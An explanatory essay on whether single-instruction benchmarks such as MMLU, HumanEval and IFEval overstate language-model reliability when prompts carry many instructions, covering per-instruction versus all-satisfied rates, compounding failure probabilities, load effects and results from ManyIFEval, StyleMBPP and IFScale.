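# Whether single-instruction benchmarks mislead about language model reliability when prompts contain several instructions

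## What single-instruction benchmarks measure and what deployed prompts contain

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes more text in reply. The company running a chat service usually places its own text, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's question. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe system prompts as instructions that apply throughout the conversation and take precedence over anything in later messages that conflicts with them. The system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents the software adds must all fit into the context window, which is the fixed maximum amount of text the model can draw on at one time.

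An instruction, which many papers call a "constraint", is one requirement that a response can meet or fail to meet, such as a limit of 100 words. The main task is what the prompt mainly asks for, such as an essay, a calculation or a program. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring them. A verifier is a program that uses fixed rules to check whether a response followed an instruction, for example by counting words. A judge model is a second language model that assesses the response. Researchers can use judge models to score qualities like a friendly tone, but judge models also make errors.

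Most of the best-known benchmarks are single-instruction, meaning each item contains one task with very few or no added instructions. It is unclear how well a good score on such items predicts a model's behaviour when a prompt contains a dozen or several dozen instructions.

### Three typical test items

MMLU, the standard question-answering benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). In one high-school item, the model must count the numbers in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, choosing from 75, 76, 22 and 23. The model only has to give a letter. In the original set-up, its answer was whichever of A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. A correct answer shows that the model ranked the right option (76) above three wrong ones, which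 blind guessing achieves a quarter of the time. Accuracy over thousands of questions is decent evidence of knowledge, but it gives no evidence about the length, format or tone of a model's writing, because each answer is a single letter.

Retrieval items test whether a model can find something in its prompt. The tester takes a long text, such as a few hundred pages of essays, inserts one unrelated sentence ("The code for the storage room is 4417"), and ends by asking for the code. A pass shows that the model can find one fact at that position in a text of that length when the question names what to look for. It doesn't show that the model would follow an instruction buried in the same spot, because no later question points back to the instruction.

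Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the 164 coding problems of HumanEval by hand. In one problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function named incr_list, a one-line description (add 1 to every element of a list) and two worked examples, and has to write the body. A program then runs the function against prepared tests, on average 7.7 per problem. A pass shows that the function gives the right output on the tested inputs. Variable names, comments and line length don't affect the score. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, also scored style, adding up to six style instructions to each of 500 problems from MBPP, a similar collection of basic Python exercises.

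Even HumanEval's single tasks vary in how many requirements they contain. Another problem is to sum the odd elements in even positions, which takes two filters and an addition. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues introduced, passed incr_list with probability 0.9 and this problem with probability 0.17. They also noted that it had trouble with descriptions of long chains of operations. Codex is now an old model, but a single task can still contain several requirements.

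### IFEval

Of the existing benchmarks, IFEval comes closest to testing instructions as such. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a set number of bullet points, forbidden words, no commas, everything in lowercase, or a prescribed closing phrase. To write the 541 prompts, they appended one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations (five paragraphs in under twenty words, for instance), had a model rephrase the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

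IFEval is close to a single-instruction benchmark. Its prompts average 1.54 instructions and 37 words, according to *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

In one of its items, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, give the name, location and year as numbered keys, and use fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London, 1876, and passes because it is short. By design, the verifier only counts words, so it would also pass a response with the wrong man in the wrong city, or one that left out the numbered keys, although the request for them is an instruction too by any ordinary reading. Purpura and colleagues make the same distinction between accuracy on the main task and compliance with the instructions around it, since a response can have either one without the other.

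Zhou and colleagues score each response strictly and loosely. For the loose score, a program tries removing the asterisks used for bold type, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, and every combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. This accepts some responses that a strict string match would wrongly fail, but it can also pass an overlong response by cutting off a line.

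### A customer-service prompt, taken apart

Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested models on prompts of the kind that clients of the company Yellow.ai write for their support agents. The one for IT support at a firm named Aperica runs to under 200 words. Split into requirements that a reply can meet or miss, it comes to about a dozen:

| No. | Instruction (paraphrased) | When it applies | Natural way to check it |
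|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn away anything outside Aperica IT support with a fixed sentence | Off-topic requests | Judge for the topic, verifier for the sentence |
| 2 | Answer the exact question, without assumptions | Every answer | Judge |
| 3 | If no accurate answer is available, use a fixed sentence about a specialist | Gaps in knowledge | Judge, then verifier |
| 4 | Use simple, conversational language | Every answer | Judge |
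| 5 | Write at most four sentences | Every answer | Verifier |
| 6 | Write at most 100 words | Every answer | Verifier |
| 7 | Explain any acronym or internal term | When one appears | Judge |
| 8 | Open with an empathetic acknowledgement | Every answer | Judge |
| 9 | Give a brief direct answer | Every answer | Judge |
| 10 | Suggest a link | If a suitable one exists | Judge |
| 11 | End with a thoughtful follow-up question | Every answer | Judge |
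| 12 | Keep items 8 to 11 in that order | Every answer | Judge |

Someone else might split the list into eight or fifteen instructions, so the instruction count a paper reports depends partly on how the instructions are divided. Only the length limits and the fixed sentences resemble anything in IFEval.

Tripathi and colleagues wrapped this prompt and the others in a second layer of instructions. The model had to answer only from supplied snippets of a knowledge base, reply in JSON (a structured format that software can read), and list the identifiers of the snippets it had used. Together, the two layers and the user's message can produce four arrangements of instructions.

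The sentence limit, the word limit, the plain language requirement and the opening acknowledgement all apply to the same reply, which has to satisfy them together. Following one instruction can also leave less room for the others. In a four-sentence reply, the acknowledgement and the closing question leave two sentences for everything the user wanted to know.

A user can put several separate tasks in one message, even if the system prompt sets none of them. For example, a user might report that the office VPN keeps dropping and also ask how to order a second monitor. Each request has its own right answer and neither depends on the other, so a model can handle one perfectly and forget the other.

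A deployed prompt can contain a sequence of dependent steps, such as picking the relevant snippets, writing an answer from them and then listing their identifiers. If the model picks the wrong snippet, the answer and the list will both be wrong, even if it carries out the later steps faithfully.

A standing rule is an instruction that stays in force over many turns or applies only under some condition. One example is the fixed refusal for off-topic requests. Fifty ordinary questions about passwords don't test whether the model will give that refusal when the next question is about cooking. Tripathi and colleagues therefore told their judge model to skip any rule that was irrelevant to the query.

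ComplexBench, a 2024 benchmark that Harada and colleagues summarise, classifies combinations of instructions in much the same way. Its types are "And" for conditions that must all hold, "Chain" for ordered steps, "Selection" for conditional choices and "Nested" for mixtures of these. It has no type for unrelated tasks placed side by side.

The Aperica prompt also contains a small conflict. Its fixed sentence for off-topic requests differs from the one the outer layer prescribes for out-of-scope queries. Taken literally, the two rules leave a model with no correct reply to a question about cooking. A set of instructions is satisfiable if at least one response could follow all of them, and this set is not satisfiable for that question. A test that includes such sets will record failures that no model could avoid.

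### How large real prompts are

The number of instructions found in real prompts varies a good deal with what researchers count. Mu and colleagues collected prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and from HuggingChat, two sites where people publish assistants they have configured, and found an average of 5.1 guardrails in each prompt. They counted only specifications that allow an objective pass or fail, such as a rule to respond in English, and left out general requests, such as one for humour. By that standard the Aperica prompt would have well under twelve, so 5.1 is best read as a low estimate of how many instructions a prompt contains.

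Files written for coding agents, programs that let a model read, edit and run code, contain far more instructions. Programmers keep a file such as CLAUDE.md in their project to tell the agent how to work there. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked these files through the histories of 1,867 projects. The median file held 39 instructions in its last recorded version, and the number more than tripled over a file's life. Chakrabarti attributes this growth to people forgetting why they added a rule and then being afraid to delete it. Maintainers who do cut instructions mostly rewrite the whole file, which then grows again.

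*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) has the widest collection of commercial system prompts, with 407 from 62 vendors. The prompts average 5,630 words for chat assistants, 3,878 for coding agents, and 1,368 for narrow or embedded assistants, the group nearest to a support agent. Even the shortest of these averages is about 37 times the length of an average IFEval prompt. Lengths vary widely within each group, however, and most of the texts are leaks or reconstructions that nobody can fully verify. The paper also compares an officially published prompt with a leaked one for each of five Claude models. The official prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and the difference is mostly material about tools, so anyone who studies only published prompts will underestimate what the model receives.

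A simple classifier put 58% of the words in the collection under tools and protocols, 12% under formatting and style, and 5% under safety policy. The classifier was right on only 35 of 48 blocks in a spot check, so the percentages are rough. Still, nearly all of IFEval's 25 instruction types are about wording, length and format, which seem to be a minor part of what developers write.

Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, avoided the problem of leaks by intercepting the requests that coding agents send to the model. They ran 1,886 releases of five agents, gave each the same 21-character message and recorded the first request. In the latest releases, that request ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code, and the user's message made up less than 0.1% of it. A real user would write a longer message, but it would have to be far longer to make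 up a large share of the request. In Claude Code, the system prompt itself accounted for only 13% of the request. Tool definitions, which give the name, purpose and input format of each tool, accounted for 77% and also contained instructions. One tool's description was 19,290 characters long and restricted the tool to cases where the user had explicitly requested it.

Prompts this long accumulate contradictions. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, examined a 1,490-line Claude Code prompt, including tool definitions, and found a general rule to always use a task-list tool and other rules to never use it when saving or submitting code. Mason classes four such clashes as critical. That rating may be a little severe, since most human readers would treat the narrower rule as an exception. But whether the model followed its instructions then depends on an interpretation that the prompt does not state.

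### Two rates

With one instruction per prompt, a single percentage describes the result. With several there are two, and they can lie far apart. Let there be $m$ prompts, let $n_i$ be the number of instructions in force in prompt $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ follows instruction $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{per-instruction rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

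$$\text{all-satisfied rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

The per-instruction rate takes the share of instructions that each response follows and averages it over prompts. The all-satisfied rate multiplies the scores for each response's instructions, which are 1 if followed and 0 if not, so one miss makes the whole response a failure. Harada and colleagues use the same formulas with a fixed number of instructions per prompt and call the results instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, respectively. IFEval's instruction-level score instead pools all instructions into one count, so a prompt with three instructions counts three times as much as a prompt with one.

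Suppose two models each write ten replies under the twelve Aperica rules, and all twelve rules apply to every reply. If each of the first model's replies breaks exactly one rule, its per-instruction rate is 110 out of 120, or 92%, and its all-satisfied rate is zero. If the second model writes nine perfect replies and breaks ten rules in the tenth, its per-instruction rate is also 92%, but its all-satisfied rate is 90%. The per-instruction rate alone cannot distinguish the two models, although the difference would matter a great deal to a company buying one.

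The gap between following individual instructions and following every instruction in a prompt appears even in IFEval, which averages 1.54 instructions per prompt. On the strict score, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. For the weaker PaLM 2 Small, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%.

Which rate matters depends on the product. A support reply with one unexplained acronym is still useful, but a reply in broken JSON may never reach the customer. Standing rules complicate both rates because $n_i$ should count only the rules that apply to the query. Crediting the model for not breaking a rule that never applied will inflate the result.

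### From a benchmark score to a deployed product

A company might see that a model answers nine in ten MMLU questions correctly, solves nearly all of HumanEval and follows nine in ten IFEval instructions, and conclude that the model will reliably do what the company's own prompt requires. That conclusion depends on four conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold. The benchmarks must test the kinds of instruction the prompt contains. There must be little or no load effect, which is the fall in the rate at which a model follows a given instruction when others are added to the prompt. The all-satisfied rate must be close to the per-instruction rate. Finally, the model must keep following the instructions in long documents, in long conversations and across repeated runs.

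Results from Tripathi and colleagues suggest that a model can do the main task well and still often break the rules around it. On 600 support queries, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 88% and had the fewest rule violations, but the judge model still recorded 660, more than one per reply on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 1,330. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The paper does not report how many rules were in force, so the counts cannot be converted into either rate. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested.

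Single-instruction benchmarks are useful because they isolate an ability. When a model fails a long prompt, the cause could be a lack of knowledge, a missed rule, a clash between rules or the prompt's length, and a short item rules out most of these causes. Such benchmarks are also easy to score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric, and anyone can rerun IFEval's verifiers on the same response and get the same result. Low scores are a better guide than high ones to performance on prompts with several instructions, because a model that cannot keep to a word limit when that is the only instruction is unlikely to manage it alongside eleven other rules.

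A further defence, that nobody built these tests to predict deployment, is only partly true. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MMLU measures "real-world *text* understanding". Zhou and colleagues opened their paper with the danger of misread instructions in settings such as healthcare, but closed it by planning to bring their prompts closer to real applications. Later benchmarks have prompts closer to real use. AgentIF, for example, takes its prompts from working agents.

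## How small failure rates multiply across instructions

The two models that each followed 92% of the Aperica rules had very different all-satisfied rates because their misses were spread differently. Most models fall between these two, and a short calculation gives a reference point for them.

Let $p_j$ be the probability that a model follows instruction $j$ in a prompt with $n$ instructions. Suppose that missing some instructions makes missing the others neither more nor less likely, which is what statisticians call independence. The all-satisfied rate is then the product of the separate rates:

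$$P_{\text{all}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If every instruction has the same rate $p$, this is simply $p^n$. For twelve rules at 92% it comes to about 35%.

| Rate for each instruction | 5 instructions | 10 instructions | 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Success rates of 0.95 and 0.99 on a single-instruction benchmark are four percentage points apart, and both look excellent. With twenty instructions in a prompt, the first model follows all of them about a third of the time and the second about four times in five. A developer who wants nine in ten replies to follow all twenty instructions needs a success rate of about 0.995 on each. IFEval contains roughly 830 instructions in total, so a model scoring 0.995 would miss only about four fewer than a model scoring 0.99.

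Real instructions differ in difficulty. *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (原田, 山崎 and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Japanese paper by the team behind *When Instructions Multiply*, gives the example of two instructions with a success rate of 0.5 and two with a rate of 0.9. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall rate of 0.20, which is lower than the 0.5 rate of the hardest instructions and lower than 0.24, the fourth power of the average rate (0.7). Unequal rates always make the product lower than the average suggests, which matters for some of the results below.

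### When failures come together

Multiplying success rates is exact only if misses are independent, and they may well cluster. For two instructions with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability of following both is $p_1 p_2 + c$, where $c$ is the covariance between the two outcomes. The covariance is positive when the model tends to follow or miss both together, which raises the probability of following both without changing either success rate.

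Suppose half of a model's prompts are easy and half are hard, and the model follows each instruction with probability 0.99 in the easy prompts and 0.81 in the hard ones. The average is 0.90. With ten instructions per prompt, the model follows all of them in 90% of the easy prompts and 12% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. If every prompt were equally difficult, with the same average of 0.90, the overall figure would be 35%.

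Correlation can only do so much, though. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, give limits that hold whatever the pattern of failures. Their subject is how many facts a model can recall from its prompt, but the formula applies to instructions equally well:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-p_j)\right) \;\le\; P_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \min_j p_j$$

On the left, the misses never overlap, so each one spoils a different response. On the right, every miss falls on a response that already fails the hardest instruction. If a developer can tolerate a share $\epsilon$ of failed responses, a success rate of at least $1-\epsilon/n$ on every instruction therefore guarantees that failures stay within that share. For twenty instructions and a tolerance of 10%, that rate is 0.995, almost exactly what independence requires. So if a developer meets the requirement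 calculated from the product, failures will exceed the tolerance only slightly, if at all, even when they are not independent.

In practice, the correlation between failures seems to be positive but modest. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations containing one to three format instructions. Every model did better than it would have if failures were independent, by an average of 3 points with two instructions and 6 points with three. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 60.5% of individual instructions in the three-instruction conversations. If failures were independent, it would have followed all three in 22% of those conversations (0.605 cubed), but it did so in 31.6%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks that make every instruction in them harder to follow, much like the hard prompts in the example above. *Large Language Models Can Follow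 Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) covered a wider range of instructions and found failures to be nearly independent, with a mean correlation of 0.067.

### Two benchmarks that change only the number of instructions

IFEval prompts with one instruction have different main tasks from those with three, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of instructions. To isolate it, Harada and colleagues built two benchmarks in which the main tasks stay the same and only the number of added instructions changes.

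Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval, a text benchmark, from 216 main tasks in IFEval and 15 of its 25 instruction types. They dropped the types that combine badly with others or that models rarely follow even alone. They listed the conflicts among the remaining types, such as all uppercase with all lowercase, and used a program to select only compatible ones. Each task appears ten times, with one to ten instructions, which gives 2,160 prompts. A verifier checks every instruction because a judge model proved too lenient.

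One five-instruction prompt asks for a blog post about getting a good night's sleep. The post must have exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter "m", at least two placeholders in square brackets and at least 400 words, and it must avoid the words "reason" and "review". None of this is difficult for a patient person. GPT-4o wrote a reasonable post but failed because it used at least four bullet points.

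StyleMBPP does the same for code, adding one to six style instructions to each of the MBPP exercises, for 3,000 prompts. The six instructions are to include the notice of the MIT License (a common software licence), indent with exactly two spaces, describe each function in a docstring (a short explanation inside the function), avoid certain clumsy comparisons, keep lines to 79 characters, and use variable names of at least three characters. Every prompt with six instructions therefore contains the same set.

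Harada and colleagues filtered out the instructions that models rarely follow, so success rates for single instructions are high almost by construction. That suits the question here, which is how well a model follows several instructions at once when it can follow each one alone.

### Multiplication and the load effect

GPT-4o followed the instruction in 94% of ManyIFEval prompts that had only one. If it followed each instruction independently at that rate, it would follow all ten in $0.94^{10}$, or 54%, of the ten-instruction prompts. It actually followed all ten in 21% of them.

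The difference arises because GPT-4o's per-instruction success rate fell when it was given ten instructions at once. At 94% per instruction, it would have followed all ten at least $1 - 10 \times 0.06$, or 40%, of the time, by the lower limit above, however the misses were distributed. It followed only 85% of the instructions, and the tenth power of 0.85 is 0.20, close to the observed 0.21.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up better. It followed 95% of instructions given alone, which predicts 60% for ten, and 93% of instructions among ten, which predicts 48%. It followed all ten in 48% of prompts. The table repeats the calculation for these two and four other models:

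| Model | Rate alone | Predicted for ten | Rate among ten | Predicted for ten | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

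The drop comes partly from multiplication and partly from the load effect. For GPT-4o, multiplication alone would have lowered the rate from 94% to 54%, and the load effect lowered it further to 21%. For Claude, the load effect accounts for only the last 12 percentage points of the drop.

The two causes also amplify each other. Claude's load effect was only two points per instruction. But near a per-instruction success rate of $p = 0.94$, each point lost lowers the success rate on ten instructions by nearly six points, because the slope of $p^{10}$ there is $10 \times 0.94^9 \approx 5.7$. A drop that most people would dismiss as noise on a benchmark is therefore serious in a long prompt.

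The last model in the table, o3-mini, did best. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thinking before its answer. Its all-satisfied rate rose with the effort setting, from 53% at low to 64% at medium and 78% at high. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, reached 38%, twice the rate of DeepSeek-V3. Its written thinking covers the instructions one by one and includes a plan for meeting each, which is probably why the thinking helps.

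For several models, the observed rate is a few points below the second prediction. Some of this gap is sampling error, which is about five points either way for GPT-4o with 216 prompts. Some comes from using averages, since unequal rates always have a lower product than equal rates with the same average. In a separate list of GPT-4o's rates for the 15 instructions given alone, the mean is 0.90, so the single-instruction prompts behind the averages may not have drawn on all types equally often.

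A better test multiplies each instruction's own rate. Harada and colleagues did this for six models. When they used rates measured with each instruction alone, the product missed the true rate of satisfying all ten instructions by 0.34 on average. With rates measured in ten-instruction prompts, the average error was 0.02. For six instructions on StyleMBPP, the errors were 0.31 and 0.01. The second method is no use for forecasting, because anyone who has measured the rates in ten-instruction prompts can count the fully compliant responses directly. But it shows that multiplying the rates is nearly accurate when they are measured with the full number of instructions, which leaves little error for correlation between instructions to explain.

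With few instructions, it matters much less whether the success rate for each instruction is measured alone or alongside the others. In a test by 原田 and colleagues on unseen combinations of three instructions, GPT-4o satisfied all three at a rate of 0.619. Multiplying the individual rates gives 0.652 when each instruction is measured alone and 0.609 when each is measured in a set of three.

They suggest two reasons why the failures look so independent. They had already removed contradictory instructions, and most of the remaining ones matter only at certain points in the writing. For example, a model adds the licence notice at the top of the file and applies the rule on variable-name length only when it introduces a variable. If that is right, instructions that apply to every sentence, such as those about tone, may not fail as independently.

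Newer models have replaced every model in the table, so its rates don't describe what a company would buy today. The balance between multiplication and the load effect has probably shifted too. In *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for code, Claude 4 Opus followed 88.8% of instructions given alone and 85.6% of instructions given in groups of five. If failures are independent, that small load effect lowers the rate of satisfying all five from 55% to 46%. Xu and colleagues found no fall in the per-instruction rate between one and three format instructions, but the all-satisfied rate dropped from 33.4% to 12.5%, which leaves multiplication as the cause.

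The format instructions in that study are unusually hard, but each task also includes an average of about seven more ordinary instructions, such as keeping to a persona. The models followed 90.6% of these ordinary instructions, but followed all of them in only 53% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model. Small failure rates therefore still compound considerably for models released in 2026, even where the load effect is small.

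### One hard instruction can decide the result

The code results differ from the text results. On StyleMBPP, GPT-4o followed 93% of instructions when given one at a time and 94% when given six together, so adding instructions did not make it less likely to follow each one. It followed all six in 68% of prompts, close to the 69% (0.94⁶) expected if failures were independent.

Almost all of the loss came from two instructions. 原田 and colleagues list a rate of 1.000 for the licence notice, the indentation and the docstring, 0.992 for the comparisons, 0.868 for line length and 0.794 for variable names. The product of these rates is 0.684, and the observed all-satisfied rate was 0.660. (Their text names GPT-4o, but the version number they give belongs to the smaller GPT-4o mini.) Anyone trying to raise this model's all-satisfied rate could work on only line length and variable names.

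Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse. Its per-instruction rate fell from 96% to 80%. If each of six instructions had an independent 80% chance of being followed, Claude would follow all six in 26% of prompts, but it did so in just 1%. Harada and colleagues trace this largely to line length. Claude kept to the 79-character limit 97% of the time when that was the only instruction and 2% of the time when it was one of six, so it could not have followed all six in more than 2% of prompts even if it had always followed the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate for the same limit fell from 99% to 20%.

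Claude's average rate over the six instructions was 0.80, but one instruction had a rate of 0.02. The other five averaged about 0.96, the same as Claude's rate for instructions given alone. Nearly all of the 16-point drop therefore comes from one instruction, not from a general effect of having more instructions in the prompt. One possible cause is that the model pasted in the licence notice with lines that were too long. If so, the number of instructions had little to do with the failure, and an automatic formatter that wraps long lines would solve most of the problem. When the all-satisfied rate is low, readers should check the rates for individual instructions before concluding that the prompt is too crowded.

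### Similar benchmark scores, different all-satisfied rates

Harada and colleagues also compare three models' scores on well-known benchmarks with their all-satisfied rates on the new ones. This is the comparison that bears most directly on whether single-instruction benchmarks mislead. HumanEval-Mul is a version of HumanEval in several programming languages.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
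|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval-Mul | 82.6 | 80.5 | 77.3 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| ManyIFEval, ten instructions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| StyleMBPP, one instruction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| StyleMBPP, six instructions | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

DeepSeek-V3 leads on all three standard benchmarks but comes last on StyleMBPP with six instructions. A company that chose it for its benchmark scores and then asked for code in a house style would have received almost no code that followed every rule. GPT-4o, which scored two points lower on each benchmark, would have followed every rule two-thirds of the time.

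Even a single-instruction benchmark made for this company would not have shown the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The row for one instruction comes from the same style rules and programming problems as the other rows, and the two models are level there. None of the standard benchmarks tests two-space indentation, but that doesn't explain why they fail to show the difference.

The comparison is imperfect because the standard scores come from DeepSeek's technical report on the original DeepSeek-V3, whereas Harada and colleagues tested a later release, DeepSeek-V3-0324. Also, with one fixed set of six instructions, a single hard one can sharply lower a model's all-satisfied rate, as line length did for Claude. DeepSeek-V3 seems to have had the same problem: it still followed 74% of individual instructions among six, which would give an all-satisfied rate of 16% if its misses were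 spread evenly. On the more varied instructions of ManyIFEval, it is about level with GPT-4o, as the standard scores suggest, and only Qwen2.5-72B does much worse. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore perform very differently on prompts with many instructions, but they don't always.

### Predicting the rate from fewer tests

Ten instructions out of fifteen can form thousands of combinations, so nobody can test them all. Harada and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the all-satisfied rate from a sample. The simplest that worked well is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability, with the number of instructions $n$ as its only input:

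$$\log\frac{P_{\text{all}}}{1-P_{\text{all}}} = a + bn$$

The left side turns a probability into a number that can take any value. The values of $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to test results. When $b$ is negative, the curve falls as instructions are added and flattens out near zero.

The regression was fitted on about half of the prompts and tested on the rest, which had different main tasks. The test prompts with five instructions for text and three for code also used new combinations of instructions. The average error on text was 0.04 at five instructions and 0.02 at ten. On code it was 0.06 at three and 0.05 at six. Adding inputs to show which instructions a prompt contained made only a small difference.

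Another method, the beta-binomial model, lets the chance of following an instruction vary from prompt to prompt, as with the easy and hard prompts described earlier. It did nearly as well on text, with an error of 0.06 at ten instructions, but on code its error was 0.19 at six instructions. It can't represent a sharp drop in the success rate for one instruction while the rates for the others stay steady.

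For GPT-4o, the estimates stabilized at around 500 prompts for text and 300 for code, both of which equal 50 main tasks at each number of instructions. A company could reasonably run a test that small on its own prompts.

Predicting beyond the tested range is riskier. When Harada and colleagues fitted the regression on text prompts with up to nine instructions, its error at ten was 0.03. The error rose to 0.09 when they fitted it on up to seven instructions, and to 0.15 on up to five. An error of 0.15 is very large when four of the six models had a true rate of 0.21 or less. A company whose prompt has forty instructions can't test with five and extend the curve to forty.

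### When the all-satisfied rate is too strict

The all-satisfied rate treats every instruction as essential and every miss as equally bad, which is sometimes wrong. In a task from Xu and colleagues, a user asks for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". It got the other two links right and followed the only other instruction. The response still counts as a failure, although few users would reject the poem over that one link.

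Similar cases arise in working software. *ANCHOR* (2026) gives coding agents tasks in real projects and a checklist of instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding agent Cline, completed 43.6% of the tasks but passed every checklist item in only 19%. At least 24.6% of the tasks therefore ended with working code that failed at least one item. Some of these failures may break a rule the project depends on and others may be trivial, but the all-satisfied rate counts them the same.

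It is better to divide the instructions into essential and desirable ones, require all of the essential ones, and report the per-instruction success rate for the rest. The alternative, an average weighted by importance, lets a response make up for a fatal error, such as broken JSON, with many small successes.

Measured reliability depends heavily on whether every instruction counts or only the essential ones. If a model follows each of twelve instructions 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it follows all twelve in 54% of replies. If only four are essential, it follows all four in 81%. Evaluators have to choose the essential instructions before seeing the results, or they will tend to keep only those the model already follows well.

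The strict rate has the advantage of not depending on how finely someone divides the prompt into instructions. A request for three bullet points of at most ten words each can count as one instruction or two. That choice may change the per-instruction rate, but it doesn't change the strict rate, because a response must follow the whole request to pass.

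## How compliance changes as the number of instructions grows

ManyIFEval tests at most ten instructions at once, while the median instruction file for a coding agent contains 39. Testing a model on dozens or hundreds of instructions at once requires a large set of instructions that don't contradict each other. The easiest kind to produce in bulk is an instruction to include a particular word in the response.

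### Five hundred keywords in a business report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark named IFScale. Every prompt asks for a professional business report with several sections and includes between 10 and 500 instructions, in steps of ten. Each instruction is "Include the exact word" followed by a keyword.

The keywords come from the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A model extracted candidate terms. Jaroslawicz and colleagues then removed duplicates, very rare words, variants of the same word and near-synonyms. From the rest they kept the 500 that were hardest for a small model to predict, so a generated report is less likely to contain them by accident.

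For each number of keywords, they drew five random samples of similar difficulty and sent the prompts to 20 models. They repeated a request if the reply was a bare list of words, a refusal of under 20 words, or a report that a judge model found incoherent. A verifier then searched the accepted report for exact matches to each keyword, ignoring capitalization, so "strategic" did not count as "strategy".

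The repeated requests keep the score focused on keywords, but they also flatter the models a little, since a deployed product may not get a second try. The score is the per-instruction rate, shown here in percent for six of the models:

| Model | 10 keywords | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3 (high effort) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
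| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at 500 keywords, 68% according to the paper's abstract. With ten keywords, every model scored at least 92%. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 grew from six points with ten keywords to 49 points with 100. Even a test with ten instructions can therefore miss most of the difference between two models.

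### Three shapes of decline

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. In threshold decline, a model includes nearly every keyword up to some number and then gets worse quickly, as o3 did somewhere after 250. In linear decline, the share of keywords included falls steadily, as it did for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In exponential decline, the share drops sharply within the first hundred keywords and then levels off at 7% to 15%, as it did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

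The line between threshold and linear decline is blurry. GPT-4.1 also lost very little before 100 keywords, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper puts in the threshold group, had already lost 15 points by 250 keywords.

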